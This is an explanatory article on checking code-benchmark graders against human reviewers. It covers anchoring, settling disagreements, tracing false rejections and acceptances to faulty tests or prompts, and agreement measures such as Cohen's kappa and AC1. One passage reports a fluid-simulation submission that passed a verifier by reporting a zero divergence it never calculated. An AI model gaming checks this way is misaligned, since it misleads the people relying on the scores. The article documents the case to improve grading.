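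Rubrics probably matter even more when reviewers judge style. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) reports that human ratings of readability, modularity and similar qualities reproduce poorly because the guidelines are ambiguous. If a benchmark only needs a verdict on whether the code works, not asking reviewers about style removes one source of disagreement.

### How many reviewers, and what they know

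Adding a second reviewer, and a third who decides when the first two disagree, catches many individual mistakes. Suppose each reviewer mislabels 10% of submissions and their errors are independent. The first two are then both wrong 1% of the time. They disagree 18% of the time, and the third chooses wrongly in a tenth of those cases, which adds 1.8%. The total error rate is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single reviewer.

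For pass/fail verdicts, this gives the same labels as a majority vote of three but takes about 2.2 reviews per submission instead of 3. The calculation fails if the reviewers' errors are related. If an unclear description misleads all three in the same way, the extra reviews do not help. A second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may also repeat a mistake in it.

Qiao and colleagues used this arrangement to check the automated judge in JoyFrontBench. Two evaluators labelled 726 pass/fail criteria and 15 comparisons without seeing each other's decisions or knowing which model had built the application. A third evaluator settled any differences. The automated judge had no access to the human labels, and it matched the final labels on 83.5% of the pass/fail criteria. Qiao and colleagues do not report how often the first two evaluators agreed, so readers cannot tell whether 83.5% is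 close to what a second person would achieve.

The skill reviewers need depends on what they judge. Crowd workers can say which of two web pages looks more like a screenshot, and *Design2Code* screened them only for location and a good record on earlier surveys. Judging a patch takes programming experience, and merge decisions also require knowledge of a project's practices, which is why METR recruited maintainers. The reviewers at Google were experienced engineers but had not written the code they reviewed, and Shi and colleagues warn that these reviewers may have lacked some context.

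Hiding the model's name prevents its reputation from influencing the verdict, but reviewers can sometimes still tell whether a human or an AI wrote the patch. METR notes that AI-written code often has recognisable patterns, and that maintainers might remember human fixes from their own projects. METR also worried that seeing several patches for the same issue might make reviewers harsher or more lenient over time. It therefore spread the patches over separate waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, and found no sign that reviewers treated later waves differently.

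Hiding the automatic grade from reviewers is harder if they need test results to do their work. METR could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. This may have made the maintainers more trusting, and if so, the true gap is larger. The four studies differ considerably in what their reviewers knew.

| Study | Reviewers per item | What they knew of the machine's verdict | How disagreements were settled |
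|---|---|---|---|
| METR, merge decisions | One | That patches had passed tests | Did not arise |
| Shi and colleagues, 115 patches | Three | That patches had passed the bug's test, but not the AI judge's verdict | Discussion |
| Qiao and colleagues, JoyFrontBench | Two, plus a third for splits | Nothing reported | Third evaluator |
| Wang and colleagues, AXIOMBench | One, with a two-expert check on 10% | Full test report and strong clues to the proposed score | No procedure reported |

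The reference solution helps reviewers understand the bug, but it can make any other approach look wrong, as the rubrics drafted from original fixes showed. A reviewer could reduce this risk by giving a first verdict from the task description alone, before looking at the reference solution.

### Labelling from scratch or correcting a proposed score

Blind labelling is slow because every reviewer has to work out what the code does. Giving reviewers a proposed score to confirm or change is faster. AXIOMBench shows how much time this saves and what the designer gives up.

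Wang and colleagues started with correct programs and had language models damage them according to set rules, such as "introduce off-by-one errors" or "introduce magic numbers" (unexplained constants). Each rule caps the score a program can receive; an off-by-one error, for instance, limits it to 2. The lowest cap among the rules applied to a program becomes its target score. Tests then confirm that programs with targets of 3 or 4 still work and that those with targets of 1 or 2 do not. For a score of 0, the researchers paired a program with an unrelated task.

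One expert with 14 years of programming experience reviewed the targets. The expert spent 14 hours on 1,962 programs, about 25 seconds each, and left 1,431 of the targets (73%) unchanged. The programs average 58 lines, so 25 seconds is hardly enough time to read one closely, let alone judge whether it works.

The expert did not have to do that, because each program came with a comparison with the correct original, the list of rules used to damage it, the full test report, a static analysis report (an automatic check of the code without running it) and a language model's report on its quality. The expert only had to judge the code's quality and decide whether the damage was minor or major. Since each rule has a fixed cap, anyone who knows the caps can work out the target score from the list of rules.

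The 73% may mean, as Wang and colleagues conclude, that the targets were already highly accurate, but it could also result from anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to a value they have already seen. An expert who is unsure whether a program deserves a 3 or a 4, and can tell that the target is 4, may choose 4 for that reason. The expert changed 531 scores, so the review was not mere approval. But without scores from someone who had not seen the clues, nobody can tell how many more should have changed.

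Two other experts scored a sample of 196 programs and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, far above the 0.66 that Google's reviewers reached with a shared rubric. The precise scale and simpler task may explain part of the difference. But if the two experts worked from the same kind of report as the first expert, they also saw the same clues to the target, which would make their scores agree more even where the target was wrong.

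These labels suit AXIOMBench's purpose of testing how well AI judges rate code. They would be much less useful in a refinement loop, because their verdict on whether a program works comes from the tests. If a faulty program passed the tests, the expert would normally score it as working. Comparing the labels with the tests' verdicts would then show excellent agreement and miss the false acceptance.

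Anchoring can hide both kinds of grader error. A reviewer who knows that a word-count function passed every test has little reason to try it with a large *k*, and so misses the crash. A reviewer who knows that another function failed on "pear fig pear fig" will look for a reason and may decide that alphabetical order was implied. In both cases the reviewer becomes more likely to repeat the grader's mistake, which raises the agreement between them.

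*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that asking people to correct a machine's output leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends letting people take the initiative and using software to reduce repetitive reading. Designers who still need the speed of correction can measure how much the machine's proposed scores influence reviewers. They can also have a few submissions labelled without those scores, or insert some scores they know are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

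### Settling disagreements

A benchmark needs one label for each submission, even when reviewers disagree. Some disagreements come from mistakes, which a discussion or a third reviewer can correct. Others arise because the task allows two answers, and a single label hides the ambiguity.

In the second part of the study by Shi and colleagues, three reviewers used shared rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 bugs. They were unanimous on 81 and discussed the other 34 until they agreed. In 15 of the disputed cases, someone had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, and in 2 the reviewers disagreed about whether the code was correct. The other 17, half of the disputes, were about the standard itself. Of these, 9 concerned whether to accept unnecessary changes, and 8 arose because the rubric was unclear, incomplete or open to different readings.

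After discussion, the reviewers marked 25 of the 34 patches invalid and 9 valid, a higher rate of rejection than among the unanimous verdicts. One likely reason is that a reviewer can point to a requirement the patch misses, but it is harder to prove that nothing is missing. If so, consensus by discussion produces stricter labels than a majority vote would.

The final labels don't distinguish patches that split the reviewers from those on which they all agreed, and this affects how well a grader appears to perform. Shi and colleagues' AI judge accepted 22 patches with a final label of invalid, and 14 of them were among the 34 disputed patches. Each of those 14 counts as a full error, although at least one experienced engineer may at first have agreed with the judge.

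Rewriting the rubric until reviewers agree can hide ambiguity in the same way. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises teams to treat the rubric as too vague if their experts' kappa is below 0.61, and to keep revising it to cover the disputed cases until kappa reaches that figure. This works if the task has a definite answer that the rubric expressed badly, but does harm if the task description itself is ambiguous.

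The description of the word-count task does not say whether "The" and "the" are the same word, so reviewers may disagree about it. If the designers add a rule to the rubric that capital letters do not matter, the reviewers will agree, but they will fail every function that counts the two separately, even though the models that wrote those functions never saw the rule. Those labels would be unfair, and a grader revised to match them would reject reasonable code.

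It is better to accept both readings, or to clarify the description and collect new submissions. Designers should also keep the original votes and the reasons for them, because the final labels do not show which submissions were disputed. Shi and colleagues did this, and reported that their AI judge's Cohen's kappa with the final human labels was 0.57 on all 115 patches and 0.75 on the 81 whose initial votes were unanimous.

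## Finding the cause of a disagreement and revising the tests

When the grader fails a submission that the reviewers accepted, the grader may be wrong, but it is easy to assume that the reviewers missed a fault in the code. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, logged 28 defects in their own benchmark's grading programs, and they had first blamed the model for all but one. Checking each disagreement in a fixed order makes it less likely that a grader's defect will be blamed on the model.

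### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

The first step is to reproduce the verdict by running the submission again in a fresh container, alongside the reference solution. If the submission passes this time, the cause is probably the environment or a test that depends on timing. If the reference solution fails too, the submission may be fine. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which measures how well AI models write tests from a program's specification, similarly requires the reviewing agent to run the failing command on the reference program before deciding why a test failed. A failure that never reached the program counts as an error, and if the program already does what the test checks for, the test is at fault.

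Rerunning the reference solution also exposes faults that appear after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) calls it *task drift* when a task changes because a package, public API or web page it relies on has changed. A reference solution that passed at release but fails now is a strong sign of drift.

The reviewer next reads the task description without looking at the reference solution, because the solution can make the original developers' choices look like requirements. Aggarwal and Hu tell their AI auditor to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and to ask whether every fix they wrote would pass the tests. A detail counts as settled if the description states it or leaves only one reasonable choice.

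The reader should still have the project's code, since the model had it. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its AI investigators each task's repository because nearby code and project conventions can often resolve an apparent ambiguity. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, gives different checks to different AI reviewers. One compares the description with the tests but cannot see the reference code, so it cannot use that code to fill gaps in the description. Another checks the tests against the reference code without reading the description.

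The reviewer then finds the failed assertion, the line in the test that compares the actual result with the expected one, and looks for a sentence in the description that supports it. *TestSuiteBench* requires the agent to quote the specification before blaming a misleading sentence or a mistaken test, and the verdict is void if the quotation does not appear there word for word. If no sentence addresses the behaviour, the specification counts as underspecified. Human reviewers could usefully follow the same rule, since people also misremember requirements.

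A false acceptance has no failing assertion to examine, so the reviewer has to find an input that the submission handles incorrectly and then determine why no test covers similar inputs.

The evidence should now point to at least one of five places.

| Where the fault lies | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Tests | They insist on a detail the description leaves open, or skip a behaviour it requests |
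| Task description | It omits or contradicts something the tests require |
| Environment | The reference solution fails, or the verdict changes between runs |
| Grader code | The submission's output is right, but the program that scores it miscalculates or misreads it |
| Reviewer | The description contains a requirement that the reviewer overlooked |

### Four faults in prompts and tests

OpenAI sorts most of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro into four categories. Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the prompt (the task description given to the model) does not specify, so many working submissions fail. OpenAI's earlier audit called these narrow tests. An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer. OpenAI previously called the tests in these tasks wide. Low-coverage tests check too little of the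 requested feature, so incomplete work passes. A misleading prompt points the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts are easy to confuse because in both cases the tests require something the prompt does not mention. Checking what the failed submission lacks helps to tell them apart. If it does everything the user asked for but in a different form from the one the tests expect, the tests are too strict, whereas if it lacks a behaviour that nobody requested, the prompt is underspecified.

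*Relic* (2026) gives examples to illustrate its principle that designers may hide test instances but not requirements. Suppose a description asks a program to read JSON and CSV files, two common data formats. A valid JSON file that the model has never seen is a fair hidden test. A test for YAML, a third format, adds a new requirement, so the prompt is underspecified. If the description asks for an error log and the test accepts only one exact wording, the test is too strict.

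Tests with low coverage can let incorrect code pass. In HumanEval, an older benchmark of 164 short Python functions, the tests tended to repeat examples already printed in the prompt. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, found that some of the benchmark's reference solutions were wrong and had still passed.

OpenAI's example of a misleading prompt is a task about writing out a table of contents. The prompt specifies the spacing character by character, and its sample line has one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the sample exactly fails.

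### Two cases from SWE-bench Verified

#### A function name the task never mentions

OpenAI describes pylint-4551, a task from the Python code checker pylint. The project includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what type a value should have. The user's sample class contains `a: str = None`, and the user would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

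Suppose a model changes pyreverse to read the hint and show the type. A reviewer tries the sample class, sees the type in the diagram and accepts the submission, but the grader fails it. The submission fails again on a second run, while the reference solution passes, so the environment is probably not the cause. The description asks for a change in the diagram and names no function.

Python stopped with an import error at line 32 of the test file, which imports three functions from pyreverse's utilities module, starting with `get_annotation`. The original developers created that function as part of their fix, and the submission has no function of that name. Because Python could not load the file, the test output contains no failed assertion, and none of the tests ran, including any for behaviour that the submission gets right.

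The tests are too strict because they require a function called `get_annotation`, which a model might happen to create but a correct fix does not need. A fairer test would run pyreverse on a small class and check the diagram. It should accept either `String` or `str`, because the user asked for `String` and the hint contains `str`.

Adding the function's name to the prompt would be quicker but might not be enough. A test that calls the function also depends on its arguments and return value, so the prompt would have to specify those too. The repairer should also check the other two imported functions, because Python reports only the first missing name.

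#### Three issues in the tests, one in the prompt

The task sympy-18199 concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which solves *xⁿ* = *a* mod *p* by finding values of *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reports that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` does not return *x* = 0, which is a root because 17 × 17 is divisible by 17.

A model adds a check for values of *a* divisible by *p*, so the function now returns the missing zero. The reviewer accepts the submission, but the grader fails it. This time the tests load and run, but the failing assertions check behaviour that the description does not mention. The developers' pull request fixed three issues (17373, 17377 and 18212) and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark took its task description from 18212 alone.

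The pull request also made the function work with composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime). This takes much more work than adding the missing zero. For example, *x*² = 4 has two solutions modulo 7 (2 and 5) but four modulo 15 (2, 7, 8 and 13). One way to find all four is to solve the equation separately modulo 3 and modulo 5, then combine the answers. A developer who had read only the report about zero would have no reason to add support for composite moduli.

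In OpenAI's current terminology, the prompt is underspecified. The designers could either remove the assertions for the other two issues or add the missing reports to the prompt, which would make the task harder.

A reader who starts from the reference solution could easily blame the model in both cases, because the pylint submission would seem to lack a function and the SymPy submission would seem to have fixed only one of three problems.

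One model passing the tests is not enough to show that a hidden detail could be inferred from the task description, because the detail may have been in the model's training data. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning on the task that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

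### Searching a whole benchmark for hidden names

Software can search for faults like the one in pylint by comparing the names in a test with those in the prompt and the original code. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) built a static audit that reads code in five programming languages without running it. The audit classifies every name, file path and literal value (such as an exact message) that a scored test depends on. On held-out examples, about one flag in nine was a false alarm (89.2% precision), and the audit missed about one real case in fourteen (92.9% recall).

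Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description did not state and a developer could not infer. Build units (pieces of code that compile together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, versus 48.4% for comparable units without one.

Some of that 32-point gap could exist because the affected units were harder in other ways. A second experiment gives better evidence that the names themselves matter. When Ding withheld one hidden name at a time from the reference solution, the unit's tests failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases. A submission can therefore fail every test in its unit because of one unguessable name, however good the rest of the code is.

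Removing the affected tests did not materially change the agents' ranking, although those tests had shifted scores within individual repositories and favoured agents that reproduced the original names. The published ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which agent is better, but the scores are less reliable for judging how much of the work each agent can do.

In four other benchmarks, the share of tasks with hidden dependencies varied with how the designers had made the benchmark. It was a third or more where the task descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, and almost zero where the designers had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

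The figure of 25 milestones covers only names and paths. It would not include a fault like SymPy's, because that prompt names the function the tests call. Someone has to compare the behaviour the prompt requests with the behaviour the tests check to find such cases.

### Faults in the grading program

Liu and colleagues found the 28 defects while building and auditing ReviveBench. Ten of its tasks require restoring software that no longer runs, and the other 13 require building engineering or business programs from a specification. Hidden grading programs, called verifiers, check the results. Of the 28 defects, 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances.

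This imbalance may partly reflect where the researchers looked, since people are more likely to investigate a strong model's failure than a pass. Liu and colleagues note that the counts describe the history of their audit and cannot be compared with models' failure rates.

Several models failing in exactly the same way was a useful warning sign of a faulty test. In one case, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. But models can also produce the same wrong answer, as in another case where four submissions gave a number that differed from the reference and the reference was right. Two parts of the benchmark's software had used different rules to measure the area of a polygon whose edges cross.

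Some accuracy thresholds were impossible to meet by following the specification. The reference programs had still passed the verifiers, which can happen when a reference program and a grading formula share an assumption that is missing from the specification. Liu and colleagues therefore solved every case with the method the specification prescribed and recorded the error. They found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet, and one case that they deleted.

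One of the two false acceptances occurred because a submission needed to pass only 90% of the cases, so 12 of the 13 circuit designs were enough. A circuit with a proven error therefore got full marks. A percentage threshold makes sense for small numerical differences, but not when a single failure proves that the program is wrong.

The other false acceptance was more serious. In a task on simulating fluid flow, one submission was a 134-line program that evaluated exact formulas printed in the specification and did not build the grid on which such a simulation runs. It also reported zero for the divergence, a measure of whether fluid appears from nowhere or vanishes, without calculating it. The program did not get full marks at first, but it passed every check after Liu and colleagues renamed one key in its output and left every calculation unchanged.

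The verifier had graded the divergence that the program reported, when it should have calculated it from the submitted flow. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the task did not require them to. Liu and colleagues therefore withdrew an earlier claim that the scores showed the ability to write such simulations.

Before the key was changed, a reviewer and the verifier would both have failed this program, but for different reasons. Checking only disagreements would miss the fault, so designers should also read the reasons for some of the failures on which both sides agree.

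### What each repair can break

Most repairs reduce one kind of error at the risk of increasing the other.

| Repair | Error it lowers | Error it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen an assertion | False rejection | False acceptance |
| Add a test | False acceptance | False rejection |
| Amend the prompt | False rejection | False acceptance, if no test checks the new requirement |
| Drop the task | Both, for that task | Neither directly, but scores become less precise and the remaining tasks may be easier |

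#### Loosening an assertion

A loosened assertion should still reject the faults the original was meant to catch. In the pylint case, a test that only looks for `str` somewhere in the diagram would accept a program that attaches the type to the wrong attribute. Checking for the type beside `a` would catch this mistake without restricting how developers organise their code.

Nukrai and colleagues kept exact checks fair by specifying the data behind them. Early in each EvoWeb application's sequence of requests, one request supplies about five to eight records with exact names and values. Later tests can then require an exact total or ranking, because any correct application should produce it from those records. The researchers also arranged the records so that a naive application gives a visibly different answer.

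#### Adding a test

New tests often check more than the description requires. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four AI coding agents wrote programs to check whether software followed a specification. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that required more than the specification did. A designer who adds tests after a false acceptance can make the same mistake, especially by copying expected values from the reference solution.

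*TestJack* (2026) divides the untested behaviour of a reference solution into what the prompt states, what it implies and what is incidental. A new test may cover stated behaviour but should not check incidental details. In the word-count task described earlier, for example, it is fair to test large values of *k* but not the order of tied words.

Implied behaviour is harder to judge. *TestJack* runs the new test on submissions that passed the old tests, and counts a model as skipping the requirement if most of its submissions fail. Developers can probably infer a requirement from the prompt if few models skip it, but the prompt may be ambiguous if many do. The share of models that skip a requirement is only a guide, because models can all misread a prompt in the same way.

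When the score is the percentage of tests passed, adding near-duplicate tests makes one behaviour count several times. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 program-reconstruction tasks, removes repeated tests for this reason.

#### Amending the prompt

Adding a sentence to the prompt can make a test fair by stating what the test requires. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, does not allow any score to depend on a fact only the task author knows. If the model cannot find the fact anywhere, the author must put it in the prompt as simply as possible or change the assertion.

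The new sentence may also reveal part of the solution. Telling the model to create `get_annotation` in pyreverse's utilities module would specify the name, but it would also reveal where to make the change, which the model is supposed to work out as part of the task. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines how hints taken from reference solutions change the information agents have.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tries to use descriptions that specify all the public behaviour the tests need, such as inputs, outputs and exceptions, without dictating how the code works inside. Three reviewers must all accept the same version of each description. However, the people and systems that wrote and reviewed the descriptions had seen the hidden tests, so they may have found the text clearer than a newcomer would. A human review of 80 requests is planned, in which the reviewers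 will not see the developers' patch.

A new requirement also needs a test. Suppose a designer adds "Treat capital and small letters as the same" to the word-count prompt but leaves the tests unchanged. A function that counts "The" and "the" separately is now wrong but still passes. *E2E-SWE* guards against this by requiring the tests to exercise every behaviour in the specification. It also requires the specification to support every tested behaviour.

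#### Dropping the task

Dropping tasks reduces precision only modestly. For a model that solves half the tasks, cutting the benchmark from 500 tasks to 400 raises the standard error of its score from about 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

The larger risk is that designers drop tasks just because they are difficult. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* keeps 575 specifications, about 13% of the benchmark's 4,404, that no blind attempt had solved but that its reviewers judged adequate. Removing them would have made the benchmark easier without making its grading fairer.

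Nukrai and colleagues allowed each of their 40 candidate applications only one automated repair if it broke the construction rules, and discarded it if violations remained. Human curators then removed candidates with repetitive or contrived requests. Together, the two stages excluded eight candidates.

### Rechecking the revised task

Designers can test a revised grader on solutions whose correct verdict they already know.

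The simplest checks are that the reference solution passes and an empty solution fails. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) built both into their process for creating tests in *ProgramBench*. Models in this benchmark receive a working program that they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way. According to Vetto, every generated test had to satisfy an automatic check of its assertions, pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program.

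If the reference solution is wrong, its passing a test is weak evidence that the test is correct. One HumanEval prompt gives the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] as 15. The two middle values are 6 and 10, so the median is 8. Some later versions of HumanEval added many more tests but used the original faulty solutions to generate the expected answers. Liu and colleagues found a similar error in a reference program whose timing rule contradicted the worked example in the specification. They recommend including a test whose answer someone has worked out by hand.

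An empty or dummy solution is also easy to reject. *GameLogicBench* uses a more demanding check in which each deliberately flawed solution contains only one defect. The solution must fail the scenarios designed to expose that defect and pass all the others. For the word-count task, such a solution could be correct except that it crashes for large *k*. If it passes every test, coverage is too low, and if it also fails the test for tied words, that test may be too strict.

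A correct solution written in a different way should also pass. ProgramBench helps by testing only what the program does, so models can organise their code in any way, and they often put it all in one large file. But when Yang and colleagues published the benchmark, none of the nine models they tested had fully solved a task, so they could not point to an independently written program that had passed a complete set of tests.

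Some of the tests had visible problems. In the discussion *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, one reader reported that the grader ignored 79 of one task's tests, about 10% of the total, because the original program apparently failed them. Ignoring such tests is sensible, but it does not show that a new program can pass all the others.

*E2E-SWE* looks for unfair tests by running coding agents on each task. For every failed test, a reviewer decides whether the code misses a stated requirement or the test rejects code that meets the requirements. This can expose a strict test even if no agent solves the whole task.

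The last check is that one solution can pass all the tests together. Two tests can contradict each other even if each can be passed alone. In the word-count task, one test might expect tied words in alphabetical order and another in order of appearance, and no sensible function would pass both.

Nukrai and colleagues checked whether the five tests for each of the 288 follow-up requests in EvoWeb could be passed together. They pooled runs from the five strongest models and found that every test had received full marks at least twice. For 284 of the requests, a single application had passed all five tests at the same point in its development. The team inspected the other four requests by hand and found no conflicting requirements.

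### Revising HumanEval

A full revision of a benchmark can take more than 100 hours. Koohestani and colleagues spent that long in 2025 turning HumanEval into HumanEvalNext with BenchFrame, their method for improving benchmarks. They went through all 164 problems by hand, corrected faulty reference solutions, clarified prompts and added tests for cases such as negative numbers and empty inputs.

An independent reviewer then spent another 16 hours checking the changes. As a result, the team redesigned 1% of the problems, added tests to 9% and made small wording changes to 15%. When they reran ten open-source models, four scores stayed the same, five moved by one or two percentage points and one fell by five.

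The difference from the original benchmark was much larger. The ten models scored 31.22 percentage points lower on average, and one, CodeQwen1.5-7B, dropped from 87.2% to 10.98%. Better tests probably explain some of the drop, since they reject wrong programs that used to pass. Koohestani and colleagues also suggest that some models had seen the original problems during training.

However, they made some problems harder on purpose and left some details of the prompts for models to infer. The lower scores could therefore be partly due to correct programs that handled an unspecified case differently from the reference solution. Human verdicts on a sample of the failed programs would show how often that happened.

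## Measuring agreement between reviewers and grader

Once reviewers and a grader have judged the same sample, the designers need to measure how well their verdicts match. The simplest measure is the share of matching verdicts, but a grader can match reviewers on 92% of submissions and still pass most of the wrong ones. Other measures correct for matches expected by chance, give partial credit when verdicts nearly match, or show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict.

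### The measures, worked on 300 test runs

Nukrai and colleagues checked EvoWeb's browser agent on 300 randomly chosen test runs, 100 from each of three types of test, covering all the models and applications. Functional tests check a newly requested feature, integration tests check that the feature works with an earlier one, and backward tests repeat a test from an earlier request. Research engineers gave each run one final label of NO, PARTIAL or YES, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The engineers saw the request, the test, and the agent's screenshots and recorded actions, but not the agent's verdict.

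| Human score | Grader gives 0 | Grader gives 0.5 | Grader gives 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 48 | 7 | 7 | 62 |
| **0.5** | 5 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| **1** | 4 | 4 | 204 | 212 |
| **Total** | 57 | 22 | 221 | 300 |

Exact agreement, *p*ₒ, is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items. The matches lie on the table's diagonal:

*p*ₒ = (48 + 11 + 204) / 300 = 87.7%.

Some of these matches would occur even if the grader ignored the applications. The engineers gave full marks to 70.7% of the runs and the grader to 73.7%, so if the grader had awarded its full marks at random, both would still have given full marks to about 52% of the runs. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, adds up this product for all three scores:

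*p*ₑ = (62 × 57 + 26 × 22 + 212 × 221) / 300² = 56.6%.

Cohen's kappa compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.877 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566) = 0.72.

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad, although confusing PARTIAL with YES is a smaller mistake than confusing NO with YES. Linear-weighted kappa gives each item a credit of 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so a half-point mismatch earns half credit. The formula is otherwise the same, with weighted agreement in place of exact agreement. Of the 37 mismatches in the table, 26 are by half a point, which gives

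weighted *p*ₒ = (263 + 0.5 × 26) / 300 = 92.0%.

The same credits raise chance agreement to 64.0%, so weighted kappa is (0.920 − 0.640) / (1 − 0.640) = 0.78. For plain pass/fail verdicts, weighted and unweighted kappa are identical.

The false rejection and false acceptance rates need a pass/fail verdict. If only a full YES counts as a pass, the engineers passed 212 runs and failed 88:

false rejection rate = correct items the grader fails / all correct items = 8 / 212 = 3.8%

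false acceptance rate = wrong items the grader passes / all wrong items = 17 / 88 = 19.3%.

The grader therefore passed almost one in five of the runs that the engineers did not pass, which is hard to infer from an agreement of 87.7%.

The last measure is the signed difference in mean score, or bias:

bias = mean grader score − mean human score = 0.773 − 0.750 = +0.023.

A positive value means the grader is lenient. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.004 to +0.051, which includes zero, so the sample does not establish that the grader is lenient overall.

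#### Clear and unclear runs

The engineers could judge 261 of the runs from the screenshots and recorded actions, and they agreed with the grader on 95.0% of these. For the other 39, the screenshots did not contain enough evidence, so the engineers inspected the application directly. They agreed with the grader on only 38.5% of those 39 runs, which account for 24 of the 37 mismatches.

Neither 38.5% nor 95.0% estimates how the grader performs on a typical run, because the first covers only the 39 runs that the engineers singled out for being unclear, and the second leaves those runs out. Designers who discarded unclear items before calculating agreement would report the higher figure and make their grader look much better than it is. Nukrai and colleagues included all 300 runs in their main results.

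Even the 95.0% may be slightly too high. On those runs the engineers relied on the agent's own screenshots, so they could both have been wrong if a screenshot was misleading. Opening the application for a random sample of the 261 would have shown how often that happened.

### High agreement with a poor grader

Suppose reviewers and a grader judge 100 submissions. Both pass 90 and both fail 2, and the other 8 are 4 false rejections and 4 false acceptances. Exact agreement is 92%, which is lower than the 94% that a program would reach by passing every submission. The reviewers find only 6 submissions wrong, and the grader passes 4 of them, so its false acceptance rate is 67%.

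The reviewers and the grader each pass 94% of the submissions, so they would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of them by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.29.

Now suppose that the reviewers and the grader both pass 46 submissions and both fail 46, and that the grader again wrongly passes 4 and wrongly fails 4. Exact agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. The grader passes 4 of the 50 wrong submissions, or 8%.

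Bias is zero in both examples, because the false acceptances cancel the false rejections. When the two kinds of error are equally numerous, kappa also has a simple form:

κ = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate.

For the grader with a kappa of 0.29, this is 1 − 0.04 − 0.67 = 0.29. The value is low almost entirely because the grader accepts wrong submissions, which is the 0.67 term.

Code benchmark samples often contain mostly correct solutions, because strong models submit few wrong ones. Agreement between reviewers and the grader can then stay high even if the grader accepts every wrong solution.

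### The dispute over kappa

Many researchers distrust kappa because it can be low when agreement is high, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* describes this as a long-standing complaint in medicine, where doctors often compare their diagnoses.

The grader with a kappa of 0.29 really is poor, so that example does not support the complaint. A stronger case against kappa is that it can change with the sample even when the grader's error rates stay fixed. If 94% of the submissions in a sample are correct, the grader that makes 8% errors of each kind still agrees with people 92% of the time and still catches 92% of the wrong submissions, but its kappa falls from 0.84 to 0.54. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this effect tends to appear once one of the two verdicts makes up more than about 60% of the sample. Kappas from different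 benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the benchmarks have similar pass rates.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 as an alternative. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For pass/fail verdicts,

AC1 = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), with *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average of the two sides' pass rates. This chance term is largest, at 0.5, when half of the verdicts are passes, and it shrinks as the sample becomes more lopsided. Kappa's chance term grows instead, and can approach 1. Gwet considers that unreasonable, according to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa among them was 0.565, whereas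 AC1 for the same pair was 0.757.

AC1 solves the problem of low values but creates a more serious problem for anyone checking a grader. The table below compares the two graders from the examples and lists the more accurate one twice.

| Sample and grader | False rejection | False acceptance | Exact agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct, accurate grader | 8% | 8% | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
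| 94% correct, accurate grader | 8% | 8% | 92% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 94% correct, poor grader | 4% | 67% | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 65% |

AC1 is highest for the grader that passes two thirds of the wrong submissions. Kappa at least ranks that grader last, but a reader could not tell from the 0.54 alone whether the grader was poor or the sample was lopsided.

Researchers still choose AC1 for lopsided samples. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, leaves kappa out of its main results because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports exact agreement, AC1 and PABAK, another adjusted form of kappa. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1, so it would be 0.84 in every row of the table and gives no information beyond exact agreement.

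*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying kappa's usual verbal labels, such as "moderate" and "substantial", to AC1. The study of personality disorders applied them anyway, and the agreement between the same two raters changed from "moderate" to "substantial" when the coefficient changed from kappa to AC1.
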